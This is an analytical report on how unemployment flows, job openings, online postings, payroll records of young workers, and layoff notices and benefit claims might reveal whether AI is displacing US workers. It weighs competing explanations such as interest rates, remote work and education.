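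The prime-age ratio is nearly useless for tracking people who never start working, because it begins at age 25. The best substitute is probably the employment-population ratio of people aged 22 to 25 who are not enrolled in school, compared with the same months of earlier years. Analysts would also need to check the share who are enrolled, because when graduates return to college for lack of work, they drop out of the ratio, which raises it.

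## Does displacement show in hiring before it shows in layoffs?

An employer that needs fewer people can often avoid layoffs by not replacing those who quit. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that 2.1% of US employees quit their jobs in October 2026. At that monthly rate, an employer that replaced nobody who quit would be 10% smaller after five months and 22% smaller after a year. It would need layoffs only to shrink faster or to cut jobs that nobody was leaving. AI could therefore remove many jobs before layoffs rise, and people looking for work would be affected first.

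### Unemployment can rise without extra layoffs

Economists often treat unemployment as the balance between two flows. Each month a share *s* of employed people (the separation rate) lose or leave their jobs and start looking for work, and a share *f* of unemployed people (the job-finding rate) start a job. Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal:

*s* × employed = *f* × unemployed

Solving for the unemployed as a share of the labor force gives:

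steady unemployment rate = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

If the monthly separation rate *s* is 1% and the monthly job-finding rate *f* is 25%, unemployment settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 25), or 3.8%. If *f* then falls to 20%, unemployment settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or 4.8%, with no increase in layoffs. The average job search lengthens from four months (1 ÷ 0.25) to five (1 ÷ 0.20). If *f* stayed at 25%, *s* would have to rise by a quarter, to 1.25%, to raise unemployment as much.

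The unemployment rate rises gradually to its new level of 4.8%. In a labor force of 1,000, about 9.6 people lose jobs and 9.6 find them each month before the job-finding rate, *f*, falls. In the first month after it falls, only 7.7 people find jobs, so unemployment rises by about 0.2 percentage points. It takes three months to rise halfway to 4.8%. A perfectly accurate estimate of *f* would show the full drop in the job-finding rate in the first month.

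The formula assumes that everyone is either working or looking for work. Suppose *f* falls to 20% as before, but another 5% of the unemployed give up looking each month. In total, 25% of the unemployed still leave unemployment each month, so the unemployment rate stays close to 3.8%. But if none of those who gave up return, after a year about 23 of the original 1,000 people have left the labor force and employment is down by about 22.

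The formula also leaves out people who go straight from a job into retirement and those who start a job without first being unemployed. Many students have a job lined up before they graduate, so they never appear in *f*. The Dallas Fed found that lower employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations came mainly from a decline in such direct moves into work, and less from layoffs or slow job finding among the unemployed.

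Most of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people out of work for less than five weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This suggests that fewer people were becoming unemployed, not that job seekers were finding work faster. November's fall in the labor force also doesn't look like the result of many people giving up on finding work, because the number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job dropped by 547,000 that month. Some of that drop is probably noise, given its size.

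### Slower job finding in exposed occupations

Federal Reserve research points to a change in hiring rather than in layoffs. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, compared occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in the occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs at a faster pace.

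In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found the same pattern after sorting workers differently. They gave each person in the CPS an exposure score based on the Eloundou rubric and an adoption score based on how many job advertisements in the person's industry mention AI skills. About a quarter of the labor force is above average on both, including many software developers, accountants and lawyers. These workers are still unemployed less often than others because they seldom lose their jobs. But since large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) arrived, their unemployment rate has risen more than that of other groups, and their job-finding rate has fallen more. Their job-loss rate has changed about as much as everyone else's.

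*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs researchers also found longer job searches, by about five weeks. A fall in *f* from 25% to 20% would lengthen searches by roughly that much. The Goldman researchers found that workers 35 or older were worst affected, whereas Kaymak found the largest rise in unemployment among the young, so it is not yet clear which age group has the most trouble.

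Some of this weakness may predate AI. Young graduates used to find jobs faster than people with only a high school diploma, but that advantage has been shrinking since about 2000, according to research by Kaymak and Alexander Cline described in Business Journal Daily's *job advantage for college grads shrinks economic adviser says*. Graduates are concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, so the continuation of this trend could look like an effect of AI in a comparison that starts in late 2022.

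### How much of the slowdown falls on exposed workers

A large fall in one group's job-finding rate may explain little of the national slowdown. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) sorts people by how firmly they are attached to work. "Primary" workers, about 55% of the population, are almost always employed. "Secondary" workers, about 14%, are also strongly attached to the labor force but lose jobs more often, and they make up most of the unemployed. The remaining 31% are often outside the labor force.

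Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for primary workers and by only 2 for secondary workers. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 and 10 points, respectively. The recent gap between the two declines is wider than in any earlier recession in the data, and it appeared while the economy was growing.

In a follow-up, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, divided the primary and secondary workers by AI exposure, which gave five groups with the weakly attached as the fifth. They then measured how much each group contributed to the fall in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. Apart from changes in the mix of the unemployed, which explained less than 3% of it, the calculation is:

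fall in overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the unemployed × fall in the group's rate)

The most affected workers, primary workers in exposed occupations, did not dominate the result because a group's effect on the overall rate depends on its share of the unemployed as well as the fall in its own rate. A group that makes up 10% of the unemployed lowers the overall rate by 1.3 points if its own rate falls by 13 points, while a group that makes up half lowers it by 2 points if its own rate falls by only 4. Exposed workers accounted for at most about a third of the fall in the overall rate, and less exposed primary and secondary workers for about half.

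AI's direct share is probably well below a third, because the exposed workers' contribution includes whatever slowed job finding for everyone. If the job-finding rate fell by 5 points among less exposed workers and by 8 points among exposed ones, only the extra 3 points would suggest an effect of AI. The calculation could also miss an indirect effect. Financial analysts who can't find work in their own field may apply for other jobs, which makes it harder for less exposed workers to get them.

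Two measures add to the uncertainty. The follow-up uses the rate at which people leave unemployment as a job-finding rate, but that rate includes people who leave the labor force, so it would also fall if fewer unemployed people stopped looking for work. The follow-up's exposure score is based on the text of AI patents and comes from a paper that predates ChatGPT, so it may not identify the occupations that language models affect most.

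The follow-up also found that a similar gap between exposed and less exposed workers opened briefly in the early 2000s. Borovičková and Macaluso link that gap to the spread of personal computers, but the dot-com crash hit programmers and financial analysts at about the same time. An analyst watching this measure in 2002 might have wrongly reported a lasting loss of office jobs.

Ahn and Carollo estimated what the slower job finding meant for unemployment. They took the long-run trend in each group's job-loss and job-finding rates, excluding the business cycle, and put it into the flow formula. They estimate that by mid-2026 the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain in an economy at full strength, was about 0.2 percentage points higher than before large language models, equivalent to about 340,000 people. A separate calculation, based on how unequal people's chances of finding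 work had become, gave 0.1 to 0.15 points. They describe the uncertainty as considerable. Actual unemployment rose by 0.7 points between November 2022 and May 2026.

That rise is harder to explain by occupation because about 0.2 of the 0.7 points came from people with no usable record of a previous occupation, nearly all of them new entrants to the labor force. Ahn and Carollo assigned them the average scores of similar people with little work history. Leaving them out hardly changed the results, but neither method can establish whether AI eliminated the jobs that new entrants would have taken.

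### Openings, hires and quits

The official source on hiring is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Each month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks roughly 21,000 workplaces how many people they hired, how many left and how many positions were open. A position counts as open if work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. The bureau publishes the results about a month after the survey month ends.

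Openings and hires can move in opposite directions. In October 2026 openings rose by 214,000 to 7.739 million, the highest since May 2024, while hires fell by 104,000 to 5.365 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Employers may not yet have found the staff they wanted, or some may have advertised jobs they were in no hurry to fill. Hires seem the more reliable warning, since some openings are never filled.

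Low hiring is still hard to interpret, because many hires replace people who have quit. About 3% of employees quit each month at the peak in early 2022. If employers replace everyone who quits, a fall in the quits rate from 3% to 2.1% lowers the hiring rate by 0.9 points without eliminating any jobs. That is a large change compared with October's hiring rate of 3.4%. Even so, people out of work have fewer positions to apply for when fewer workers quit.

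Falling job openings in JOLTS have already been a prominent false alarm once. In 2022 the economists Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers argued that openings could not fall far from their record level without a large rise in unemployment. The openings rate fell from 7.5% in March 2022 to 4.0% in December 2025, but the unemployment rate rose by only about one percentage point.

The most serious gap in JOLTS for detecting the effects of AI is that it does not record occupations. Irwin reports that openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the sectors that seem most vulnerable to AI. Those figures are evidence against a deepening slump in white-collar hiring. But a bank that had stopped hiring analysts and started hiring AI engineers could report the same number of openings as before.

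The CPS can fill part of this gap, because it records occupations and asks most workers whether they still have the same employer as a month earlier. Ahn and Carollo found that moves between employers have declined more for highly exposed workers in high-adoption industries than for other groups. This could be an earlier sign than unemployment, since a programmer who can't get a better offer stays in her job and isn't counted as unemployed. But she might also stay because she is nervous about the economy, even if other employers would hire her.

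### Online job postings

Online job advertisements are available within days and name the occupation, often with the skills and experience required. Companies such as Indeed and Lightcast collect millions of them. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Smith (2026) regards them as an early place to see automation. In a companion article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) concludes that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

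Postings measure advertising, which can differ a lot from hiring. One advertisement may cover 20 positions, and many jobs are filled without one. Ghost listings, which employers publish without intending to hire soon, are a particular problem. The recruitment software company Greenhouse estimated in 2024 that about a fifth of the listings on its platform were ghost listings. Suppose 80 of 100 listings are real. If real listings fall to 70 and ghost listings rise to 30, the total is unchanged although real demand has dropped by an eighth. A constant share of ghost listings would matter less, because the total would still follow the trend in real listings.

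Ahn and Carollo combined postings with JOLTS to make up for some of the weaknesses of each:

openings in an occupation = sum over industries of (JOLTS openings in the industry × occupation's share of the industry's online postings)

If finance had 400,000 openings and 15% of its postings were for accountants, it would add 60,000 to the estimate of accountant openings. The estimates for all occupations always add up to the JOLTS total, so a general rise in ghost listings can't inflate that total. The estimates will still be wrong if employers advertise some occupations online more than others, or publish more ghost listings for them.

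Another measure divides job openings by the number of unemployed people who would typically move into those occupations. For highly exposed workers in high-adoption industries, this ratio has been below its pre-pandemic level since 2023, while for workers with low exposure it has largely returned to that level. Fewer openings per job seeker would explain the slower job finding better than a change in how hard people search would.

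### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest recent estimate of lost hiring comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research organization, and a group called RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that in November 2026 the two organizations put white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if it had stayed on its 2005–2019 growth path. Their report argues that the 1.5 million missing workers were never hired.

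The number depends heavily on that path. The gap is about 4.7% of current white-collar employment and built up over roughly seven years, so it would disappear if annual growth after 2019 would have been about 0.65 percentage points lower than before even without AI. A trend starting in 2010, at the low point after the Great Recession, would probably be steeper and make more jobs appear to be missing.

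Other reasonable comparisons give quite different answers:

| Comparison for white-collar employment | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Its own level in April 2023 | 0.7 million |
| Its 2005–2019 path | 1.5 million |
| Growth since April 2023 at the same rate as all other jobs | about 1.8 million |

The last figure assumes that the rest of the economy had about 125 million jobs in April 2023. The rest of the economy has since added 4.4 million jobs. Much of that growth was in health care, which expands as the population ages, so that growth is a demanding standard for office work.

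Slower population growth should also bend the path downward. Suppose lower immigration and more retirements have reduced the number of jobs the economy needs by 60,000 a month since the start of 2025. Over 22 months that is 1.3 million jobs. White-collar work is about a fifth of employment, so it would account for about 260,000 of them. The immigration surge of 2022 to 2024 had the opposite effect, so the net correction could be smaller.

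The two organizations acknowledge that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap. The reversal is more relevant to the 700,000 jobs lost since April 2023. Employers that had hired too many people would cut back until employment returned to its normal path, but this alone would not leave employment 1.5 million below that path. Higher interest rates could, because they discourage hiring.

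White-collar employment fell by 700,000 while other employment grew, and this part of the estimate does not depend on a trend. This decline seems to be good evidence of weak demand for office workers, but it does not identify the cause. The figures on entry-level jobs are a little more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole had hardly changed.

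### An early signal with several possible causes

In most recessions layoffs jump first, and slower job finding then keeps unemployment high, as Michael Elsby, Ryan Michaels and Gary Solon showed in 2009. The recent combination of slow job finding and layoffs near historic lows is therefore unusual for a recession. Employers would produce this pattern if they were using AI to avoid replacing people who leave. But they might also stop hiring while keeping their staff because they are unsure about the economy, or about what AI will soon be able to do. Ahn and Carollo suggest that both kinds of uncertainty may be part of the explanation.

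The timing of the fall in job openings fits rising interest rates at least as well as it fits AI. The openings rate peaked in March 2022, the month the Federal Reserve began raising rates and eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) offers this explanation for weak entry-level hiring. It also quotes an IT services firm that "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead", so both may have contributed.

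The recovery in 2026 helps separate the effect of AI on hiring from temporary weakness in the labor market. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw growing evidence that the labor market was strengthening again, and Ahn and Carollo report that job finding and job switching have recently improved among the most exposed workers. Meanwhile, AI use kept spreading. Smith reports that two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms were using AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier. If AI were the main cause of the weak hiring, job finding in exposed occupations should have worsened as more firms adopted it. The improvement suggests that much of the earlier weakness was temporary, although a general recovery could be hiding a smaller lasting loss.

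Weak hiring therefore seems to be an early sign that workers are in trouble, without showing clearly whether AI is displacing them. The evidence for AI displacement would be much stronger if job finding stayed low in occupations exposed to AI while it recovered elsewhere, just as manufacturing jobs kept disappearing during the expansion after 2001.

Detecting such a gap takes time. The CPS probably follows only about 350 unemployed people from highly exposed, high-adoption work from one month to the next. With a true job-finding rate of 25%, chance could move one month's estimate by more than four points in either direction, so a fall to 20% would be hard to distinguish from noise. Analysts would need to pool at least three months of data before and after the change, which would use up most of the few months by which the job-finding rate leads the unemployment rate. They would still detect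 the fall before any rise in layoffs if employers were shrinking by not replacing people who quit.

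## Do payroll records of young workers give an early warning?

The Current Population Survey interviews too few people to show quickly what is happening to young workers in particular occupations. Payroll companies have much larger samples. ADP, the largest in the United States, handles pay for firms that together employ more than 26 million people, and its monthly records include each worker's employer, job title, age and salary. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to track employment in jobs exposed to AI. It treats workers aged 22 to 25, who depend most on new hiring, as the early warning.

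### How the study sorts workers

ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 standardized job titles to official occupation codes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Eloundou rubric to rank the occupations by exposure and split them into five groups. Each month they count the full-time employees of each age group in each exposure group.

The sample includes only firms that appear in ADP's payroll records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because headcounts would otherwise jump whenever a large employer joined or left ADP. It has 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) counted 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25. The CPS reaches only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

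Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is the shortfall relative to that growth:

gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap came from slower hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

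The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, publishes similar figures on a monthly updated dashboard. According to its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), early-career employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations since November 2022 and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over about three and a half years, these rates produce a gap of about 18%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. So the shortfall is roughly 0.9% of all jobs in the sample, which would be hard to see in a total that grew by about 6%.

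The dashboard's figures for men and women suggest that the gap has recently widened more slowly. Since November 2022, growth in the most exposed jobs has been lower than in the least exposed by 5.8 points a year for young women and 5.2 for young men. For the latest year, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures imply differences of only 1.8 and 4.2 points. The difference in growth shrank for women mainly because the least exposed jobs also began to decline, by 3.6%. Those jobs are a small part of the sample, so this decline may be noise, but it looks more like general weakness in hiring than an effect of AI.

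Payroll data are available quickly. The August 2026 paper included data for June, whereas government figures with comparable detail can take most of a year to appear. Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, almost three years after it began to open. As with Chinese imports, much of the delay was the time it took someone to make the comparison.

### Allowing for trouble at particular firms

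A few struggling employers could produce such a gap. Suppose a software company loses customers and cuts its whole staff by 20%. Most of its young workers are programmers, so the cut would look like an effect of AI exposure. To deal with this, the study also compares young workers within the same firm, using a model of roughly this form:

log(young workers in an exposure group at a firm) = usual level for that group at that firm + effect of the firm's fortunes that month + effect of exposure that month

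If the number of young programmers at the company falls by 30% and the number of its other young staff falls by 20%, the 20% is counted as a firm-wide effect. That leaves a relative fall of 12.5% among the young programmers (1 − 0.70 ÷ 0.80). The method cannot remove the effect of a shock to only some of a firm's jobs, such as a cancelled software project.

The 2025 version reported a firm-adjusted fall of 16%, which is not comparable with the later 19%. The 2026 version leads with the simple gap instead because it requires no modeling choices. The firm-adjusted estimate still points to a decline, but its precision depends on which firms the researchers include, and it was more sensitive than the simple gap to changes in data processing.

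### What the sample leaves out

A fixed set of firms excludes any that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the period. If a graduate joins a new startup instead of a bank in the sample, the sample shows one job fewer even though she is working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample. That wider sample still covers only ADP's customers, which tend to be larger than average and include relatively few shops and restaurants.

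About 30% of workers in the payroll records have no job title. The dashboard drops anyone without an occupation code, while the August paper fills some of the gaps with the same person's title from another month. Payroll records also leave out people who are out of work, so they cannot show whether the graduates these firms did not hire are unemployed, studying or working elsewhere.

The omissions seem to matter, because the American Community Survey, which covers the whole country, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that is not statistically significant. The gap in the ADP data for the same years is 13.2 points.

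The gap in professional, information and financial services is similar in both sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. But in education, health care and public administration, ADP shows a gap of 7 points, while the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25 points faster than unexposed ones. Changes in the Census Bureau's population weights may explain part of this difference. The payroll gap therefore seems a fair guide to young people's jobs in white-collar industries, but the 19% should not be applied to the whole country.

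Government records of employers support the direction of the result. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which combine employers' reports with information about their workers. The indicators give workers' ages and industries but not their occupations, so the study ranks industry-state combinations by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it was stable in less exposed industries.

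Fewer hires caused most of that decline, yet the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because it divides hires by employment, which had also shrunk. An industry that goes from 40 hires among 100 young workers to 35 among 88 has almost the same hiring rate, although it hires 12.5% fewer young workers. The number of hires is therefore a better early warning measure than the hiring rate.

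### Interest rates and the 2022 timing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several rival explanations by comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in some other respect. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms with records since January 2018.

| Held constant | Difference (percentage points) | 95% range |
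|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All of these | −8 | −19 to +3 |

The first argument for interest rates as the cause is timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, point out in *Looking for the Ladder* that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates. By June 2023, nearly half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. Companies had only been able to build ChatGPT into their own software since March 2023, and OpenAI did not launch a business version until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services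 within six months.

They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop all hiring for a year without laying anyone off, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The 25-year-olds turn 26, and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. If the freeze is worse in exposed occupations, it produces a gap like the one in the ADP data.

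Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little AI exposure. Their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and reflects mainly goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025.

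As for the aging effect, the researchers find a similar gap at ages 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree, where people start work earlier. The gap also kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall.

The decline is also more than the reversal of a pandemic boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022, the first 13 points of the fall had already undone the boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

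The critics, however, seem to be right about the early timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the firm-adjusted decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier declines. An analyst who saw the gap in mid-2023 and blamed AI would probably have been wrong about the main cause.

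### Remote work

The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI because both affect mostly the same jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often employers offered remote work. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. They argue that managers find beginners harder to supervise and train at a distance, so employers with remote staff prefer experienced applicants.

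Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI exposure and remote work separately, the junior share of hires fell about four to five percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. When they put both measures in one model, the remote-work effect hardly changed, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

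When two measures are this similar, a statistical model tends to attribute the effect to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI score would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. They also found that, among employers with a similar mix of occupations, the junior share fell more at those that had offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 than at those that had not.

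In the ADP data, by contrast, allowing for remote work lowers the gap only from 18 points to 15, and the gap also appears in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a seniority label based on job titles and work histories. A 40-year-old starting a new career could be junior under the seniority label but not by age.

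Remote work may also have made junior jobs easier to hand to AI. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, David Deming suggests that the pandemic did this by splitting those jobs into separate, routine tasks. If so, dividing the decline into a remote-work part and an AI part would make little sense.

### Education

Controlling for the share of workers with a degree reduces the gap more than controlling for any other factor, from 18 points to 9. In the larger sample of firms present since 2021, the same control reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer statistically significant.

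Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller estimate would be more accurate. But AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that a degree certifies, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's effect.

The two explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% of workers with degrees. But poorly prepared graduates cannot be the whole explanation. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, with a gap visible for workers up to age 30.

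### Firms that use AI

The exposure scores used so far do not show which employers have adopted AI. A more direct test is to check whether junior workers do worse at firms that use AI than at firms that don't.

Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger combined American résumés with job advertisements, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at these firms fell sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment changed little, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Lambert and Schindler add that slower hiring drove the fall, not departures or promotions. Comparing firms in this way gives better evidence for an AI effect than comparing occupations. But firms do not adopt AI at random, and early adopters may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors, such as having hired too many in 2021.

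Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys about AI use at work to government employment registers. They found that young workers in occupations exposed to AI lost ground relative to older workers, as in the United States. But the Stanford lab reports that the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the employer encouraged staff to use AI.

The Danish result is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which an employer introduces AI and then needs fewer beginners. But it does not rule out every effect of AI. Staff may use chatbots without their employer's encouragement, which would make the comparison between employers less reliable. An employer that has not adopted AI might also delay hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon.

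Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which firms had adopted AI, because ADP removes the firms' names. Instead, they compared states by how much people use Claude relative to the size of the labor force. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. States with heavy use probably also have more technology firms and more remote work, so this comparison adds little evidence.

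### The same gap after earlier recessions

If the gap were specific to AI, it should not have appeared before. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for it in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. They compared the change in employment at ages 22 to 24 with the change at 35 to 44:

relative change = (young in exposed industries − young in others) − (older in exposed industries − older in others)

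Each term is a change in the logarithm of employment, so the result is close to a percentage. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, young workers' employment fell by about 13% in exposed industries and rose by 9% in others, so the ratio of exposed to other employment fell by 20%. The same ratio fell by about 5% for the older group, which makes the young workers' decline relative to that group 16%. The same calculation gives a relative decline of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18% for 2008–09. Generative AI did not exist in either period, so an analyst who relied on this measure alone would have raised two false alarms.

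After both earlier recessions, however, employment in exposed industries also fell among older workers. This time, older workers' employment in those industries rose slightly, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small fall. There has also been no recession since 2022, and the gap has usually been smaller than it is now in periods without a recession.

Other checks make the result less certain. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned exposure among industries within the same broad sector, the recent gap was not unusually large compared with the gaps this produced (p = 0.12). In the CPS, the relative decline is about 12% when they add up employment nationally, but only 2%, and not statistically significant, when they weight every combination of occupation, state and month equally.

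### Are the young ahead of everyone else?

The comparison with canaries holds only if whatever hurts the youngest workers later hurts others. There is little sign of this after more than three years, because experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept gaining jobs.

Young workers might be affected first simply because firms are hiring little, which Iscenko and Curto Millet describe as usual in a slowdown. EPI notes that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and infers that AI is unlikely to be the cause. But a general slowdown does not explain why young workers' employment grew by 10% in jobs less exposed to AI at the same firms.

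Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations using Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations, which separates those where people hand over a task entirely from those where they work on it with the AI. Where the share of fully delegated tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 10 percentage points more. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with employment at those ages. A slowdown or remote work would not obviously produce this difference between delegated and collaborative use, but scores based on Claude conversations have the faults that Yin and Ogut identified.

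Even if AI is responsible, the damage may never spread to experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and manuals more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which older workers have more of. Industrial robots in Germany likewise harmed mainly new entrants. The loss of entry-level jobs there made up most of the displacement, and was not an early warning of later layoffs, because no wave of layoffs followed.

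The payroll gap looks like a useful early warning for young people entering office work and is unproven for everyone else. It would become more convincing as a general warning if it spread to older workers, but that spread will be easy to misread. The beginners whom firms did not hire in 2023 are now mostly in their late twenties. If they never catch up, a gap will open at ages 26 to 30 even if AI displaces nobody of that age.

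People who are now 30 or older give clearer evidence because they were at least 26 when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and most had already started their careers. The dashboard shows faint signs of a gap up to age 34. In the August paper, the shortfall for workers aged 31 to 34 in the most exposed occupations is only one to three points and is not statistically significant. If that shortfall grew over several months while less exposed workers of the same age kept gaining jobs, it would be much stronger evidence that displacement was reaching people with established careers.

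## Can layoff notices, benefit claims and employers' own statements identify AI as the cause?

Payroll records show which jobs are shrinking, but researchers have to infer the reason. Employers presumably know more about why they cut jobs, and since 2025 several governments and survey researchers have begun asking them about AI, but their answers are hard to trust. Layoff notices and benefit claims are better evidence that jobs are being lost, but most give no cause, and a hiring slowdown doesn't produce either one.

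### Notices before mass layoffs

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires US employers with 100 or more employees to give workers at least 60 days' written notice of a large layoff. According to *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2022), an employer must give notice if it closes a site and 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs. It must also give notice if it cuts 500 or more jobs at a site that stays open, or 50 to 499 jobs if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. An employer that lays off 300 of the 1,000 people at an office therefore doesn't have to give notice.

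Layoffs within 90 days can count together, so splitting a layoff into parts does not always avoid the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. But a company that cuts 40 jobs every four months never reaches the threshold. Federal law requires the notice to give the site's address, the date of the first job losses and the number of workers affected, but not the reason for the layoff.

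Krolikowski and Lunsford collected about 75,000 notices from 33 states, covering more than 8 million workers. After the number of workers on a state's notices rose, new benefit claims and unemployment rose and employment fell. The relationship was strongest over the following two months, which matches the 60-day rule. Adding the notices to a forecasting model improved predictions of the national unemployment rate more than two months ahead.

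Collecting the data takes up some of the two months' notice, because a month's total is available about two weeks after the month ends. The total for March, for example, is ready in mid-April, a month before a layoff announced in mid-March takes place. In a sudden crisis there may be no warning, and most notices in 2020 and 2021 came on or near the day of the layoff. Replacing staff with AI usually takes planning, so employers should be able to give full notice.

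A bigger problem is that the notices cover only about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs, partly because most layoffs are too small to qualify. A single company can also distort the figures, as United Airlines did in January 2003 with two notices covering almost 20,000 workers around Chicago. An unexpected rise in notices also had no short-term effect on the job-finding rate, where most of the recent weakness in AI-exposed occupations has appeared.

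### Weekly benefit claims

New claims for unemployment insurance are the fastest official sign of job loss. The Department of Labor publishes them every Thursday for the week that ended the previous Saturday, and they cover layoffs of any size.

But many unemployed people never file for benefits. In a 2018 Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, about three-quarters of unemployed people who had worked in the previous year had not applied since their last job. Graduates looking for a first job lack the earnings record to qualify, and so do most independent contractors. People who have stopped looking for work generally cannot draw benefits either.

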